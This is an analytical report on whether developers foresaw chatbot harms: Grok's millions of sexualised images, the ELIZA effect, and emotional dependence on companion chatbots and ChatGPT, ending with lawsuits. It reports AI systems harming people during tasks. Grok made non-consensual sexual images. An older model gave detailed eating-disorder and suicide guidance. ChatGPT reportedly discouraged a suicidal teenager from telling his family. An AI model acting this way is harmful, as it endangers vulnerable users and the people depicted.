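The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, was one of two organisations that estimated how many of Grok's images were sexual. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made between December 29 and January 8. With the help of AI, it classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised. Applied to the total, that share gives about three million sexualised images. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports this estimate and the calculation behind it.

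The New York Times obtained its total from a company that collects posts on X. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) describe how the newspaper then ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images, one to detect women and the other to identify sexual content. Journalists checked a selection by hand. The newspaper estimated that at least 41% of the total, or at least 1.8 million images, were sexual images of women.

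| | Center for Countering Digital Hate | The New York Times |
|---|---|---|
| Period | December 29 to January 8 | December 31 to January 8 |
| All images by Grok | 4.6 million | 4.4 million |
| Images examined | 20,000, chosen at random | 525,000, from January 1 to 7 |
| Who had to appear | Men, women or children | Women |
| Share judged sexual | 65% | At least 41% |
| Estimate | About 3 million | At least 1.8 million |

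The two extra days explain very little of the gap, since applying the newspaper's 41% to the larger total still gives only 1.9 million. Nearly all of the difference comes from what each organisation counted. The Center included men and children, and it classed a picture as sexualised if it showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothes such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. The Times counted only women and aimed for a cautious figure.

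Musk's picture of himself in a bikini fits the Center's definition, because he is a person in swimwear, but not the newspaper's, because he is a man. It isn't a sexual deepfake, because he shared it himself. Both organisations judged the pictures by what they showed and did not assess consent, which can't be determined from a picture alone. Some unknown share of the three million must therefore be jokes, pictures that users made of themselves, or images of people who do not exist. However, the requests and the accounts of women who were digitally undressed in public suggest that a great many were none of these.

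The Center's estimate for children rests on 101 images in its sample. Each represents about 231 images, which gives 23,338. With sampling error alone, the true figure could be anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000, so later accounts that say "at least 23,000" are too confident. The estimate also relies on judging ages from appearance. Sampling error is proportionally much smaller for the three million figure, at about 30,000 either way, and the definition of what counts affects that figure far more.

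Conger and colleagues compare these numbers with a forum for sexual deepfakes that held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. This gives an idea of the scale, but it compares pornographic videos with still pictures that were often milder. No large social network had previously made such images itself and posted them in public, and the letter of August 2025 had not predicted this.

### What people inside the companies knew

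In early 2026, Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin of the Washington Post interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI for *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*. Two people told them that safety teams at X had repeatedly warned managers, in meetings and messages, that the AI tools could let people make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. Some safety staff also struggled to find out which team at xAI to contact.

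If the warnings were as described, they are the strongest evidence in the history of sexual deepfakes that the harm was foreseen, because they went to the managers responsible. But the sources spoke from memory, after the scandal, and although the reporters had copies of some company documents, they do not quote any of the messages. Courts may eventually obtain those messages. Until then, the letter from the fifteen groups is better proof that someone foresaw the harm, and the Post's article is a good reason to think that managers at X did too.

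The article also suggests that the harm was visible well before December. From the spring of 2025 onwards, one person who worked with Grok's image generator often saw requests to undress someone, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. In June, a post on X complaining about such pictures got more than 27 million views. Both facts weaken any claim that xAI could not have known how people would use a photo editor. The 90% figure is one worker's impression, but if it is roughly right, the company already had the result a pre-release test would have produced.

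Two of the Post's sources said that xAI's AI safety team, whose job was to prevent major harms such as cyberweapons, had two or three members for most of 2025. In early December, three senior people responsible for product safety, AI safety and the model's behaviour announced that they were leaving. Meanwhile, Musk was promoting a new measure of success, "user active seconds", the time people spent talking to Grok. This looks like Merton's "imperious immediacy of interest". In the short run it worked, as average daily downloads of the Grok app were 72% higher in the first 19 days of January than in the same part of December.

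X and xAI were separate organisations in practice, and different steps failed at each. X seems never to have formally listed the risk. European law requires the largest platforms to report every year on the risks of their services. According to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), none of the three reports X has filed mentions Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". X's existing filters also helped little, because they looked mainly for known illegal images and the Grok images were new.

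Someone at xAI must have thought of the risk by August 2025, because the Spicy setting did not work on real photographs at the start. What happened between then and December is unclear, because xAI has published no test of the photo editor and did not answer the Post's questions. If xAI did not test how the editor handled requests to undress people, it failed at the third or fourth step. If it did test this, the result must have been bad, given what Grok did within days of the release, and xAI failed at the fifth step.

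### The companies' replies and the later restrictions

X's first reply, in early January, was a warning from its safety account that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, as Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports. Users who make such images are to blame, but a company that plans for malicious users, as most do, has all the more reason to ask what they will do with a new tool.

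Musk said that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok" and that Grok would refuse to produce anything illegal. He added that "adversarial hacking" of its instructions might sometimes lead to something unexpected, and that the company would then fix the fault immediately. The first statement is compatible with the Center's estimate, which covered sexualised pictures and not only naked ones. The explanation about hacking does not fit the events well, because most people had simply asked Grok for the images in public.

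On January 8 X limited image-making by the Grok account to paying users, which sharply reduced the number of images. The following week it said the account would no longer produce pictures of real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis". The restriction mostly worked on X, though Grok would still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's own app and website still made sexual images in private. X also said that some of the limits applied only in places where such pictures are illegal, and the Post found that Americans could still make them in the app.

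Reports of failures continued. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit material still on the platform. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), citing Reuters, reported in October that Grok had made sexualised images of people even when users told it the subjects had not consented. By then xAI had had ample warning, so these later failures are harder to excuse than the first.

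### Enforcement by December 2026

Regulators opened cases quickly but have been slow to decide them. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, began investigating X on January 12. In February it concluded that xAI itself was outside its powers (Digital Policy Alert, 2026), so the British case concerns the platform that spread the images, not the company that built the model. In October Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. One of these duties, in force since March 2025, is to assess the risk of such content properly, which amounts to a legal version of the second step. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows the case still open, with no provisional finding. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

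In the United States, Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Demands Action from xAI* (2026) announced a January letter to xAI from a bipartisan group of attorneys general, and California opened its own investigation. The same month, women whose pictures Grok had altered brought a proposed class action alleging that xAI "knew the danger", according to Bloomberg Law's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026). The company, since renamed SpaceXAI, asked the judge to pause the case or move it to Texas, but the judge declined, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. If the case reaches the exchange of evidence, it may show whether xAI tested for that danger.

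In July, xAI itself sued Minnesota over a law that, from August 1, banned apps and websites that let users make sexual images of people without their consent. The company argued that the constitutional right to free speech protects such tools (Stan (2026), *xAI sues Minnesota over the first US ‘nudify’ ban*). By early September it had failed to block the law, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026).

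A court in Amsterdam went further in March and threatened xAI with a fine of €100,000 a day if Grok kept producing nude images of people without their consent, according to King Law (2026), a firm that recruits clients for suits against xAI. The firm says xAI argued at the hearing that nobody could guarantee that people would not abuse the system. The Reddit user had told Cole much the same in 2017. No developer can guarantee this, but it can test before release how often its system refuses such requests.

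The European Commission opened its own investigation of X in January and had not announced a decision by early December, when a European ban on AI "nudification" apps began to apply. Vergnolle, who has studied X's risk reports, doubts another rule will help much while the Commission has yet to enforce the existing rule that required X to look for the risk.

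## The ELIZA effect: crediting a chatbot with understanding

The ELIZA effect is harder to show than sexual deepfakes, which people could warn about by pointing to pictures. It is a belief in the user's mind, so nobody can measure it by counting posts. The warnings about it are also much older, and began with ELIZA, a program that people used through a typewriter.

### How ELIZA worked

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA between 1964 and 1966. A user typed a sentence, and the program replied without working out what the sentence meant. It scanned the sentence for keywords, picked the highest-ranked one, and applied a rule attached to that word (Weizenbaum, 1966).

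Suppose the user types "It seems that you hate me." One rule for the keyword "you" looks for any words, then "you", then any words, then "me". It splits the sentence into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". A second rule joins "What makes you think I", the third piece and "you" to make the reply "What makes you think I hate you". ELIZA would do the same with any other verb in the third position, including a made-up one.

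ELIZA ranked its keywords, which made its replies look more perceptive. "Everybody" could outrank "I", because Weizenbaum thought that people who complain about everybody usually have someone in mind. "I know everybody laughed at me" could then prompt "Who in particular are you thinking of". If a sentence contained no keyword, ELIZA typed a stock remark such as "Please go on", or went back to something the user had said earlier. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, a woman says early on that her boyfriend made her come here. Much later she types only "Bullies", and ELIZA asks whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come here. The program had only stored her earlier sentence and put a stock phrase in front of it, though the question reads like insight.

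The rules were in a separate file, called a script. The famous script, DOCTOR, imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly turns the patient's own statements into questions. Weizenbaum chose this role because a therapist can appear to know nothing. If a patient mentions a boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. Users made the same assumption about the program, and so supplied most of the intelligence in the conversation themselves.

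### What Weizenbaum saw, and what others added

Weizenbaum (1966) gave only one sentence of evidence, which said that some subjects "have been very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human. He did not say how many, or what he had told them beforehand. He added that ELIZA showed how easily a program could create an illusion of understanding, and so perhaps of judgment that deserved to be believed. He wrote that "a certain danger lurks there," because people were making more and more important decisions in response to computer output and had to judge how far to trust it.

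The best-known story about ELIZA comes from *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (Weizenbaum, 1967). Weizenbaum wrote that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for a long time, asked to try it. After typing a few sentences, she turned to him and said, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?" He noted that she knew she was talking to a machine, so the story doesn't show that she mistook ELIZA for a person. She may only have wanted to type something private without her employer watching.

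According to the same paper, Weizenbaum told new users to imagine a problem they might take to a psychiatrist, to pretend they were talking to one, and never to leave that role. Some of the intimate talk he saw may therefore have been acting, which further weakens the evidence.

Weizenbaum's language became much stronger in his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*. *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (Berry and Ciston, 2024) quotes passages in which he recalled being "startled" by how deeply people became involved with the program. He had not realized that very short exposures to it "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". He meant that ordinary people treated a simple program as though it understood them, not that they developed psychiatric delusions, as some chatbot users have since done. He was relying on recollection and did not report how many people reacted this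 way.

Weizenbaum and others later changed the story. In 1967 he wrote that the idea was the secretary's, but in a recording broadcast by 99% Invisible he said that he had asked her to his office and sat her down at the keyboard. The Attic's *Joe and ELIZA* has her ask for privacy in the middle of the conversation about the boyfriend. Berry and Ciston found that writers often merge her with the woman in that conversation. They also found signs that someone had edited the conversation before it was published. In a version from March 1965 the user hopes to get along with her father, but in the published version it is her mother. They had wondered whether Weizenbaum invented both women, but by August 2024 they were fairly sure that they knew the secretary's name.

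Another witness, the AI historian Pamela McCorduck, watched a visiting computer scientist named Yershov try a similar program at Stanford University. He typed that he was tired and far from home, and the program asked about his family. According to the Computer History Museum's *The Promise of the Doctor Program*, he then confided intimate worries about his wife and children while several people looked on. His expertise evidently did not stop him, but people also confide in diaries without thinking that the paper understands them, so this story too is better evidence of confiding than of belief.

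### Being polite to a computer

Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, two researchers at Stanford, later drew on experiments to argue in *The Media Equation* (1996) that people treat computers, television and new media like real people and places.

Nass helped test this idea with a rule of manners. People usually judge someone's performance more kindly when that person asks than when a third person does. In the first study in *Are people polite to computers?*, 30 people did a task with a computer that communicated in text and then rated its performance. Some gave their ratings to the same computer, others to an identical computer, and others on paper. Those who answered the computer they had worked with rated it more favourably, and their ratings varied less. A second study, also with 30 people, had the same result with computers that spoke.

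With three conditions, each study had only about ten people per condition, and later results are mixed. *Media Equation Revisited* reports politeness among 63 people who talked for ten minutes with Max, an animated character. In *The Media Equation Does Not Always Apply*, 25 people who tried handheld computers and smartphones listed fewer likes and more dislikes when the device was present. *Media Inequality in Conversation*, by Shechtman and Horowitz, found that people behaved differently in typed conversations with computers than with people. The media equation is therefore probably too strong as a general law, although some people clearly respond socially to some machines.

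Politeness is also a behaviour, and a person can be polite to a computer out of habit while knowing that it has no feelings. The finding should still interest chatbot developers, who collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes inside the chat. If users are polite to the chatbot they are rating, those votes will be slightly too favourable.

### From parrots to LaMDA

By 2020, language models could write fluent text on almost any subject. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, wrote a paper on the models' risks with colleagues including Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's Ethical AI team. In the paper, which appeared in March 2021, the researchers called the models "stochastic parrots" because they thought the models stitched language together without any connection to its meaning.

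The paper covered many risks, including energy use and prejudice in the training data. Bender and colleagues also warned that people find meaning and intention in fluent text even when nobody meant anything by it. Most of the harms they traced to this involved readers mistaking a machine's text for the words of a person or organisation that can answer for it. For example, extremists might fill a message board with such text to make their movement look bigger. Thinking that a chatbot understands you, even though you know it wrote the words, is a different mistake.

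In December 2021, Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, published a list of 21 risks of language models. One was that users would see a chatbot as human-like and rely on it too much or use it unsafely. Another was that a chatbot could exploit users' trust, for instance to obtain private information. These warnings were more useful to a tester than the one in the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, because they connected the mistaken belief to what users might do as a result. They also came from within the corporate group that was building the chatbots.

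Six months later, Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, said publicly that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, or able to feel. Prater (2022), in *Google employee reportedly put on leave after claiming chatbot became sentient*, reports that he likened it to a child who happened to know physics. Lemoine had started talking to LaMDA to check whether it used hate speech (Tiku, 2022, *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life*), so a test for one harm revealed another. Tiku also reports that in January of that year, Google researchers wrote that people might share personal thoughts with chatbots that impersonate humans, even when they know the chatbots aren't human.

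Google put Lemoine on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality policy. Vice's *Google's AI Isn't Sentient, But It Is Biased and Terrible* reports that a spokesperson said today's conversational models "are not sentient". That may be a good answer to Lemoine, but it doesn't address the warnings, which were about what people would believe. Lemoine, an engineer in Google's own Responsible AI organisation, had come to believe that a chatbot was sentient.

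Within a week, Gebru and Mitchell (2022) wrote in *We Warned Google that people might believe AI was sentient* that this was "exactly what we had warned would happen". "Exactly" is a bit strong. Before Google fired them, they had warned that people would perceive a mind behind fluent text, as Lemoine did. But the consequences they feared in 2022 were that excitement about sentience would distract people from problems such as prejudiced output, and that people would blame the program for the company's wrongs. Neither is a harm to the user who holds the belief. They also complained that AI companies encouraged the mistake. The Google vice president who dismissed Lemoine's claims had called LaMDA an "artificial cerebral cortex" in *The Economist*.

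Their article appeared too late to warn about Lemoine, but five months before ChatGPT. For that release, it counts as a public warning in a national newspaper, supported by a real case.

### Testing the chatbot or asking the user

Weizenbaum proposed a suitable test in his 1966 paper. An experimenter would tell people that they were communicating with a machine, let them talk to it, and find out what the conversation had led them to believe about it. In *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, Shrager (2024) argues that Weizenbaum built ELIZA for such research and never intended it as a chatbot. An unpublished outline among Weizenbaum's papers describes experiments of this kind, but he didn't carry them out. Psychiatric researchers in Boston used ELIZA to study conversation, but users' beliefs were not their main subject. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel came closer to Weizenbaum's test, using a different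 program, but never published the work.

*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a modern two-part test. In the first part, one language model plays a user and has hundreds of five-turn conversations with each chatbot, covering eight scenarios. Three other language models then check the chatbot's replies for 13 human-like behaviours, such as expressing empathy, and words such as "I" are simply counted. The researchers tested four models from 2024 (Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large). All four behaved in similar ways, and most of the behaviours first appeared only after several turns, so a test that grades a single reply would have missed much of this.

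In the second part, 1,101 people talked either to a chatbot with many of these behaviours or to one with few. The first group thought their chatbot was more human-like, which makes the automated scores more useful. But the researchers ran this part only once, to check the method. Each new model goes through only the automated part, whose simulated user has no beliefs to measure.

ELIZA had no life story, claimed no desires, and mostly asked questions, so it would probably score low on many of the 13 behaviours. Yet some people were hard to convince that it wasn't human. A test of a chatbot's behaviour can therefore miss a user's belief that it is human. It can also raise a false alarm, because a chatbot may chat warmly with a user who knows it is a machine. The newer OpenAI tests that use simulated users have the same limitation.

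A developer who wants to know what users believe about a chatbot has to ask them, and has to choose the questions carefully. Anyone who thought ELIZA understood them was wrong. That is harder to say of a current chatbot, which can explain a physics problem or find the mistake in a long program, and "stochastic parrot" describes it less well than it described GPT-3. Narrower questions have clearer answers, such as whether users think the chatbot worries about them between conversations, or whether they would follow its advice over a doctor's because they feel it knows them. Testers could ask these questions before and after a few weeks of use.

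This would require far fewer people than looking for rare harms, which even an A/B test on thousands of users can miss. If the 1,101 people were split evenly, each group had about 550. If 40% of one group and 50% of the other held some mistaken belief, the difference would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

### A tendency or a forecast?

A developer might object that Weizenbaum described a human tendency and did not predict harm from any particular product. This is largely fair. His 1966 warning does not specify a product, date or number of victims, and "a certain danger lurks there" could describe almost any later problem with computers.

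Weizenbaum did become more specific about one use, psychotherapy. Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist at Stanford, wanted to develop programs like ELIZA to treat patients. In 1967 Weizenbaum declined to pursue the idea himself and thought technical problems would delay it for a very long time. He later attacked it in public as wicked, mainly because he objected morally to handing human care to a machine. He did not predict that people would use a general-purpose chatbot as a therapist without anyone prescribing it.

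However, a warning about a tendency, unlike a forecast, can be checked without waiting for the product. The tendency appeared in a secretary, a computer scientist and a Google engineer, with different programs over more than 50 years, and less consistently in experiments. These stories are weak evidence of how common the tendency is, but they are a good reason to find out before offering a far more fluent program to millions of people. The warning was also specific enough to base a test on, since Weizenbaum had more or less written the test himself.

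Researchers therefore foresaw that users would credit chatbots with understanding, but they foresaw the harm only vaguely. Google and DeepMind had reached the second of the five steps by January 2022, because researchers at both had listed the risk. OpenAI had reached it by August 2024, when its system card for GPT-4o discussed people treating the model as human and becoming attached to it, but gave no score for this. The process failed at the third step, because none of these companies appears to have had a pre-release test of what users believed. OpenAI could have added a rough test to what it already did. It was asking some users which of two answers they preferred, and could have asked a few of them whether they thought ChatGPT cared about them.

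## Emotional dependence on companion chatbots

In 2020, two years before ChatGPT, OpenAI was selling other companies access to its language model. One customer was Replika, an app for creating AI friends. Some OpenAI staff looked into the app's effects on its users that year, which gave the company an early view of users' dependence on companion chatbots.

### OpenAI's debate over Replika

Replika grew quickly during the pandemic, and OpenAI's safety and policy researchers began to pay attention. Artem Rodichev, then Replika's head of AI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that many users fell in love with their chatbot companions. Steven Adler, one of those researchers at OpenAI, remembered forum posts by people who said they needed their companions to manage suicidal tendencies.

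Gretchen Krueger was alarmed that people trusted the model while they were mentally vulnerable, because nobody had trained it to give therapy. She tested how it answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance.

The staff then argued about AI companionship and emotional manipulation in memos and on Slack. Krueger and some others thought it was risky to let Replika use the model, while their opponents thought adults should be allowed to do what they wanted. The opponents' position is reasonable, since a companion may comfort someone who has nobody else to talk to, and OpenAI would have been deciding for people it had never met. But it is weaker for users who want to stop and can't. It also assumes that users know what they are choosing, and few could have known how the model answered questions about suicide, which Krueger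 learned only by testing it.

Replika and OpenAI stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for "adult content". This addressed the sexual messages but not the attachment, because people can depend on a companion that never mentions sex. The rule applied to outside developers, whereas OpenAI's next big product was its own chatbot. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, joined the company in the summer of 2022, after the debate was over.

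Krueger and Adler described all this about five years later, and nobody has published the memos. Still, the reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, and the 2021 policy shows that the company acted on the subject at the time. It is less clear how much of the debate was about dependence. Krueger tested for dangerous answers, but a model that handles every question about eating disorders well may still be hard to give up. For dependence itself, the staff had only the forum posts, but those came from people using OpenAI's own model, and this remains the best evidence that a developer's staff foresaw the harm.

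### Warnings from outside the company

Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave a more general warning in her 2011 book *Alone Together*. After watching children with electronic pets and old people with a robot seal called Paro, she concluded that people grow attached to machines that seem to need their care. She feared that they would come to prefer such company because it demands less than friends do. Turkle was writing about toys and robots, so a developer could hardly have learned from her book which chatbot to test, or how.

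Replika's users later behaved much as she had described. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a post from about 2022 by a user who knew that the companion was a program but worried about what would happen to it if they could no longer talk. It also cites a study of posts by Replika users, in which Linnea Laestadius and colleagues found that many felt obliged to attend to the chatbot's supposed needs. The study appeared online at the end of 2022, so it could have informed every version of ChatGPT except the first.

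Other early research was more favourable. In a survey of about 1,000 students who used Replika, roughly 3% said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The lead author runs an educational AI company, and 404 Media points out that the answers date from late 2021, before major changes to the app. After users complained in 2023 that their companions had become sexually aggressive, Replika cut back the sexual content so far that it ended some users' long-running romantic role-play. Many said this pushed them into crisis. In effect, this was an unintended test of withdrawal. The distress doesn't prove that the companions had been bad for users, but it shows that some people found them very hard to lose.

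### Testers who said they would miss the chatbot

The subject came up again at OpenAI in early 2023, after Microsoft's Bing search engine, which used OpenAI's technology, told a newspaper columnist that it loved him. It came up a third time in 2024, over a voice mode for ChatGPT that sighed and paused as if for breath. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, outside testers said "thank you" to it more often, and some told it "I'll miss you" when the testing ended.

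OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, published that August, quotes a similar remark: "This is our last day together." OpenAI judged such remarks harmless in themselves but a reason to keep investigating. It wrote that talking to the model might help lonely people but might also reduce their need for human contact and affect healthy relationships. It added that a model that does tasks for users and remembers details about them creates "the potential for over-reliance and dependence".

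In this warning, the developer itself identified the system, the kind of harm, and even the feature that might cause it. But the card has no test result for emotional reliance, only a promise of further study. People were already using the text version of GPT-4o by then, and OpenAI released the voice mode before the study began.

### The survey and the three million conversations

OpenAI ran that study in late 2024 with researchers from the MIT Media Lab. One of the researchers told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that it was like "going into the darkness trying to see what you find", because OpenAI had never studied its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT before.

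The first half, reported in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), compared "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of the voice mode on at least one day, with a random sample of voice users. In November 2024 a pop-up asked members of both groups 11 multiple-choice questions. It drew 4,076 responses, 1,743 of them from power users.

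The two groups gave similar answers, though power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, to find it more comfortable than talking face to face, and to be upset when its voice or personality changed. Only a minority of either group considered it a friend. The survey probably missed some of the users most relevant to it, because replying was voluntary and the pop-up appeared only on the website, while voice mode was at first available only on phones.

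The researchers also had a language model check more than three million conversations for 25 emotional signs, so that no human had to read them. The signs included users seeking support and the chatbot calling someone by a pet name. Among about 6,000 power users who mostly spoke English, most rarely or never had conversations with any given sign. For the top tenth, the signs appeared regularly, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of all conversations. Most people's habits hardly changed over three months, though a few became more emotional with the chatbot and others less. The researchers could not tell from the data whether the chatbot or something else in the users' lives had caused these changes.

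### The month-long trial

The second half was an experiment. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each participant to use text, a neutral, professional voice, or a more expressive "engaging" voice. They also assigned each participant to have personal conversations, non-personal conversations, or whatever conversations they liked. They recruited 2,539 people and paid $100 to those who finished. Only 981 did, about 109 in each of the nine groups, and those who dropped out may have felt differently about the chatbot.

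Participants filled in questionnaires on four outcomes: loneliness, how much they socialised with other people, emotional dependence (such as distress at being apart from the chatbot), and problematic use (compulsive use with bad consequences). The table gives the main results. Its last three columns are regression coefficients, which estimate how the final score varied with one factor while allowing for the others, including the person's first score, age and gender.

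| Outcome and scale | Average first score | Longer daily use | Neutral voice compared with text | Engaging voice compared with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1 to 4) | 2.22 | +0.03 | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Socialising (0 to 5) | 3.23 | −0.05 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Emotional dependence (1 to 5) | 1.45 | +0.10 | −0.07 | −0.11 |
| Problematic use (1 to 5) | 1.20 | +0.04 | −0.03 | −0.04 |

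The difference linked to longer use grows with the time a person spends, while the differences between the voices and text are fixed and tiny. For example, people with the engaging voice ended about a tenth of a point less dependent, on a scale from 1 to 5, than text users who spent the same time. Most participants were hardly dependent at all. The average was 1.45 after a week, when the researchers first measured dependence.

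Heavy use went with worse results on all four outcomes. Phang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.217 between time spent and the change in socialising. Squaring that shows that differences in use account for about 5% of the variation in how people's social lives changed. This is a weak predictor for any one person, but it might still matter for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

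The researchers had expected realistic speech to draw people in emotionally. In an earlier sample of nearly 400,000 ordinary conversations, most of the emotional signs had appeared three to ten times as often in voice as in text. But when they assigned people to voice or text, they were surprised to find that the voice users were no more emotional than the text users, and by some measures less so. The earlier difference probably arose because people who want an emotional conversation choose to have it aloud.

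However, the trial doesn't fully rule out harm from the voice mode. Text users spent an average of 4.35 minutes a day with ChatGPT, compared with 5.56 for the neutral voice and 6.16 for the engaging one. The researchers assigned the versions at random, so the voices themselves probably caused the extra use. The comparison in the table adjusts for time spent, so if longer use is harmful, it leaves out any harm a voice could do by keeping people talking. The small advantages of voice also faded among heavier users, and heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less than heavy users of text.

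Dependence may also develop without romance or confiding. Among heavy users, people whom Fang and colleagues told to discuss impersonal topics, such as how historical events shaped technology, became more dependent than people who could discuss anything. The researchers suggest that some users may come to rely on a chatbot for decisions instead of comfort. If so, OpenAI's 2021 ban on adult content would not have prevented this kind of dependence.

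### Did heavy use make people worse off?

The trial can't show whether longer chatbot conversations led people to spend less time with friends, because participants chose how long to talk beyond the daily minimum. People who were already withdrawing from their friends may have turned to the chatbot, or something else, such as losing a job, may have caused both the withdrawal and the longer conversations.

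The researchers could partly check the second explanation. People who socialised less at the start did use ChatGPT more, but the correlation was only −0.09, and longer use was still associated with less socialising after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting score. So differences at the start don't explain the whole pattern. But the first questionnaire couldn't capture later events, such as a breakup in the second week, that might have led someone both to socialise less and to use ChatGPT more.

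In ordinary use, voice seemed to go with much more emotional conversation, but the difference disappeared when people could no longer choose whether to use it. The link with heavy use might shrink in the same way, but nobody has yet put it to the same test. Researchers could ask a random half of a group of heavy users to cut down, then compare the two halves a few months later. This would be easier to justify than asking people to talk to a chatbot for hours a day.

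The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Participants as a whole ended the month slightly less lonely and socialising slightly less, but the holidays might explain both changes. Knox and colleagues say that an AI companion harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it, or with a more responsibly designed one. The trial could not compare people with and without a chatbot, but it allowed a limited comparison of designs, between three versions of ChatGPT, and the differences were small.

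A company can see who spends hours a day with its chatbot, and could check whether those people are all right without first establishing whether heavy use is a cause of emotional problems or only a symptom.

### Why short tests miss dependence

The heaviest user in the trial averaged less than 28 minutes a day. Some of the people Hill and Valentino-DeVries wrote about had talked to ChatGPT for many hours a day, over weeks or months. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that even four weeks may be too short to show longer-term effects, and most pre-release chatbot tests last a single conversation.

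Signs of heightened attachment are also rare. At the rate OpenAI later estimated, a trial of 981 people would include only one or two such users. Phang and colleagues write that the harm from repeated use may not occur within any single conversation, and that testers may be unable to detect it from the model's replies alone. For example, a chatbot's kind replies might each pass a test even though the person receiving them has stopped seeing friends.

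In an A/B test that measures how often people return, dependence may look like success, because users who find a chatbot useful and users who can't stop talking to it both come back every day. OpenAI has tracked how often people use ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month since early 2023.

Developers had ways around the problem of time. Replika's users had been using companion chatbots for years, so a developer could have asked them about their experiences before releasing anything. OpenAI could also have followed users after a release and used what it learned to decide on the next version. Neither would have prevented every harm from the first ChatGPT, but both could have informed the many updates that followed.

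### The Character.AI case

Many of the people asking what developers knew are suing them. In October 2024, Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI, its founders and Google. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February, aged 14. The Pulitzer Center reports that she alleged he had become obsessed with a chatbot on Character.AI's app, which lets users talk to invented characters.

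Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked on chatbots at Google. Garcia alleged that Google knew from its own research how dangerous the technology could be. Some public evidence supports this. Both founders co-wrote the January 2022 paper on LaMDA, which warned that people might share personal thoughts with human-like chatbots. That warning came before Character.AI's release, but sharing personal thoughts is not the same as dependence, and the paper did not predict a death.

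The companies asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that the constitutional right to free speech protected the chatbot's words. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to accept this argument at that stage. She let most of the claims continue, including some against Google, and held that the app could count as a product for claims about its design. Google said it was a separate company and had not designed or run the app.

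A judge ruling on this kind of request assumes that the plaintiff's facts are true, so Conway did not decide what anyone had known. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, on terms they did not publish, so no court will decide that question in this case. By then Character.AI had stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

### The suits against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who had signed up for ChatGPT for help with schoolwork, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family. After the suit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, and its *Helping people when they need it most* lists strengthening them as ongoing work. But in its formal answer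 to the suit that November, the company blamed the death partly on Raine's misuse of ChatGPT, including "unforeseeable use".

The admission and the defence are hard to reconcile. A teenager confiding in a chatbot over many weeks is the kind of use that OpenAI's staff had argued about in 2020, and Krueger had tested an older model with questions about suicidal thoughts. Her findings make it difficult to call such use unforeseeable, though they don't prove that ChatGPT caused this death, which is a separate question for the court.

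Dozens of private suits have followed. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers a suit by a mother who alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. California's courts are handling many of the group's cases together. These are all allegations by people with a stake in the outcome.

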